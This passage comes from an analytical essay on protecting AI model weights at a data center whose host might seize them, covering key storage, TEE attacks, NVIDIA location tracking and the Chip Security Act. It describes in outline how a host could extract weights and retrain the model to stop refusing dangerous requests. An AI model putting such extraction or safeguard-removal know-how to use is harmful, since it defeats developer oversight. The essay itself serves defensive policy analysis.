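| Nowhere at the site | Nothing | 600, falling as servers fail |
| In the memory of each serving guest | The serving program, as long as its guest keeps running | 600, falling more slowly |
| Sealed on each serving server | The whole server | 600, for as long as the CPUs last |
| In a key service at the site | Any server the service accepts | 1,000 |

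A developer can limit the damage by sealing keys on only a few servers. If 20 of the 600 can restart on their own, the friendly site's customers still get some service during a long outage at the broker, and the host of a seized site ends up with 20 durable copies. The developer can also split the data key, sealing one part and leaving the other with the broker. The broker can then block a restart by withholding its part, but an outage at the broker also prevents restarts, which is the problem sealing was meant to solve. A local key can also carry an expiry date, but a server that has been off and has no outside connection may be unable to verify the current date.

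### Weights outside the TEE

Published physical attacks show that a host can recover small secrets from a protected machine. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD servers, but it did not extract model weights or read a GPU's memory.

An attack on the CPU's memory doesn't directly reach weights that are already in GPU memory. The data key is much more exposed, because it is a small secret that passes through the CPU's protected memory at every start.

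The order of events also favors a developer that has left no keys at the site. A host would normally have to switch a server off to attach equipment to its memory, which would destroy the running copy, and the server couldn't get another key when it came back on. If a sealed key were stored at the site, the server would unseal it at every start, and the host could keep trying until an attack worked. This is probably the best argument against local keys at any site that might change hands. A host that prepared its equipment before the seizure, while the broker was still releasing keys, would have the same advantage even without local keys.

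Customers' queries are at risk along with the weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who wants to take weights out of a private AI cloud has to break the same protections that secure users' queries. Breaking those protections to reach the weights also exposes the queries, at least in part, because a host that can read a guest's memory can read what customers are asking. The developer should warn customers as soon as it suspects a break.

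Once the host has a readable copy of the weights, that copy will run on any computer with enough memory, even if the developer refuses requests, revokes certificates and destroys every key it owns. The host could also send the copy abroad in under half an hour over a fast connection.

The host can also keep using any model it makes from the weights. It can train the model further on its own data, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or use it to teach a smaller model. Each result is a new file that the developer never encrypted. The developer might recognize a derived model by its answers, particularly if it had put slightly different marks in each site's weights, though further training could remove the marks. Recognizing the model would help in court or in working out which site leaked, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the model.

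### Whether the hardware has an off-switch

The host's remaining access would matter less if the GPUs could be switched off remotely, but NVIDIA says they can't be. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of a bill before Congress, quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news, reported that NVIDIA says the same about its fleet-monitoring software. Outsiders can't fully verify these claims because they can't inspect all of a GPU's firmware, but a developer shouldn't plan on having a remote off switch.

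NVIDIA signs the firmware its GPUs run. It could in principle write a version that wouldn't work at a particular site, but the host would have to install it.

The fleet software, Fleet Intelligence, tells NVIDIA's customers where their chips are and how they are working. According to The Decoder's summary of a Reuters report, customers install the software themselves, and it estimates location from network delay, with help from the GPU's confidential computing functions. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip to a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The host can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but it can't make the signal travel faster. To make the chip seem closer, the host would need a genuine chip near the server that sends the signal, or a stolen signing key.

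On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and would help customers prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described the program as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing may have been deliberate, since three days later senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about advanced chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

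Tracking is useful against smuggling, where the chips move. At the example site they stay in the same building, so their reported location would remain correct even if they had the wrong owner. The host could also remove the software or block its traffic. If 8,000 GPUs suddenly stopped reporting, NVIDIA might notice before the developer did, which would provide a useful early warning. If the host later shipped the GPUs abroad and a buyer connected them with the software running, tracking might also reveal their new location. Neither detection would stop the 600 running copies.

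### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would include it and two other chip proposals in their version of the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported on November 18 that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

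The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether somebody has diverted the chip illegally, but it needn't be electronic. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists three methods and lets the department approve others. The three are regular on-site audits, certifications by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, and location checks using a signal from a trusted server.

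None of these is an off-switch, and the bill seems to have been written to reassure people who feared one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause under which nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) That clause would still leave a manufacturer free to add such a mechanism, although the group says the bill forbids them.

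Opponents worry that the proposal could lead to further controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points to another provision, which would have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need additional mechanisms. These could include workload checks, performance reductions or a kill switch. The center also argues that the tracking mechanism could create new weaknesses. That concern seems fair for any software that must run on every exported chip and communicate with an outside server, although an attacker could do less damage with a location check that can only report than with a kill switch.

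Supporters of tracking have mostly won the dispute over whether it would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, supports location checks based on signal delay, which developers have already demonstrated on H100s. Rehman argues that the bill is too weak because its inspections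 are "periodic" instead of random, which would let a smuggler move the evidence before inspectors arrive, and because its deadlines are too long for such a fast-moving field.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would come much closer to an off-switch. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. A license works better against a hostile host than a remote "off" command, because the host can block a command but can't forge a renewal. In the example, a government could decline to renew 8,000 licenses.

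Anyone who took over the licensing service could threaten to stop every licensed GPU in the world, including those in hospitals and power companies, and a long outage might stop them by accident. Foreign buyers would be giving the US government a veto over their data centers, and some would look for other suppliers. The developer couldn't decide to stop a host's GPUs itself. It would have to persuade officials to do it, and the host might belong to an ally.

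The effect would also depend on how often the chip checked its license. A check only when the GPU starts or connects would not stop the 600 serving machines, just as the key broker does not. If the chip needed a new license every week, withholding it would stop both the chip and the running copy within a week, even if the developer had built no expiry into its own program. An extracted copy could still be moved to GPUs made before the law or to another country's chips.
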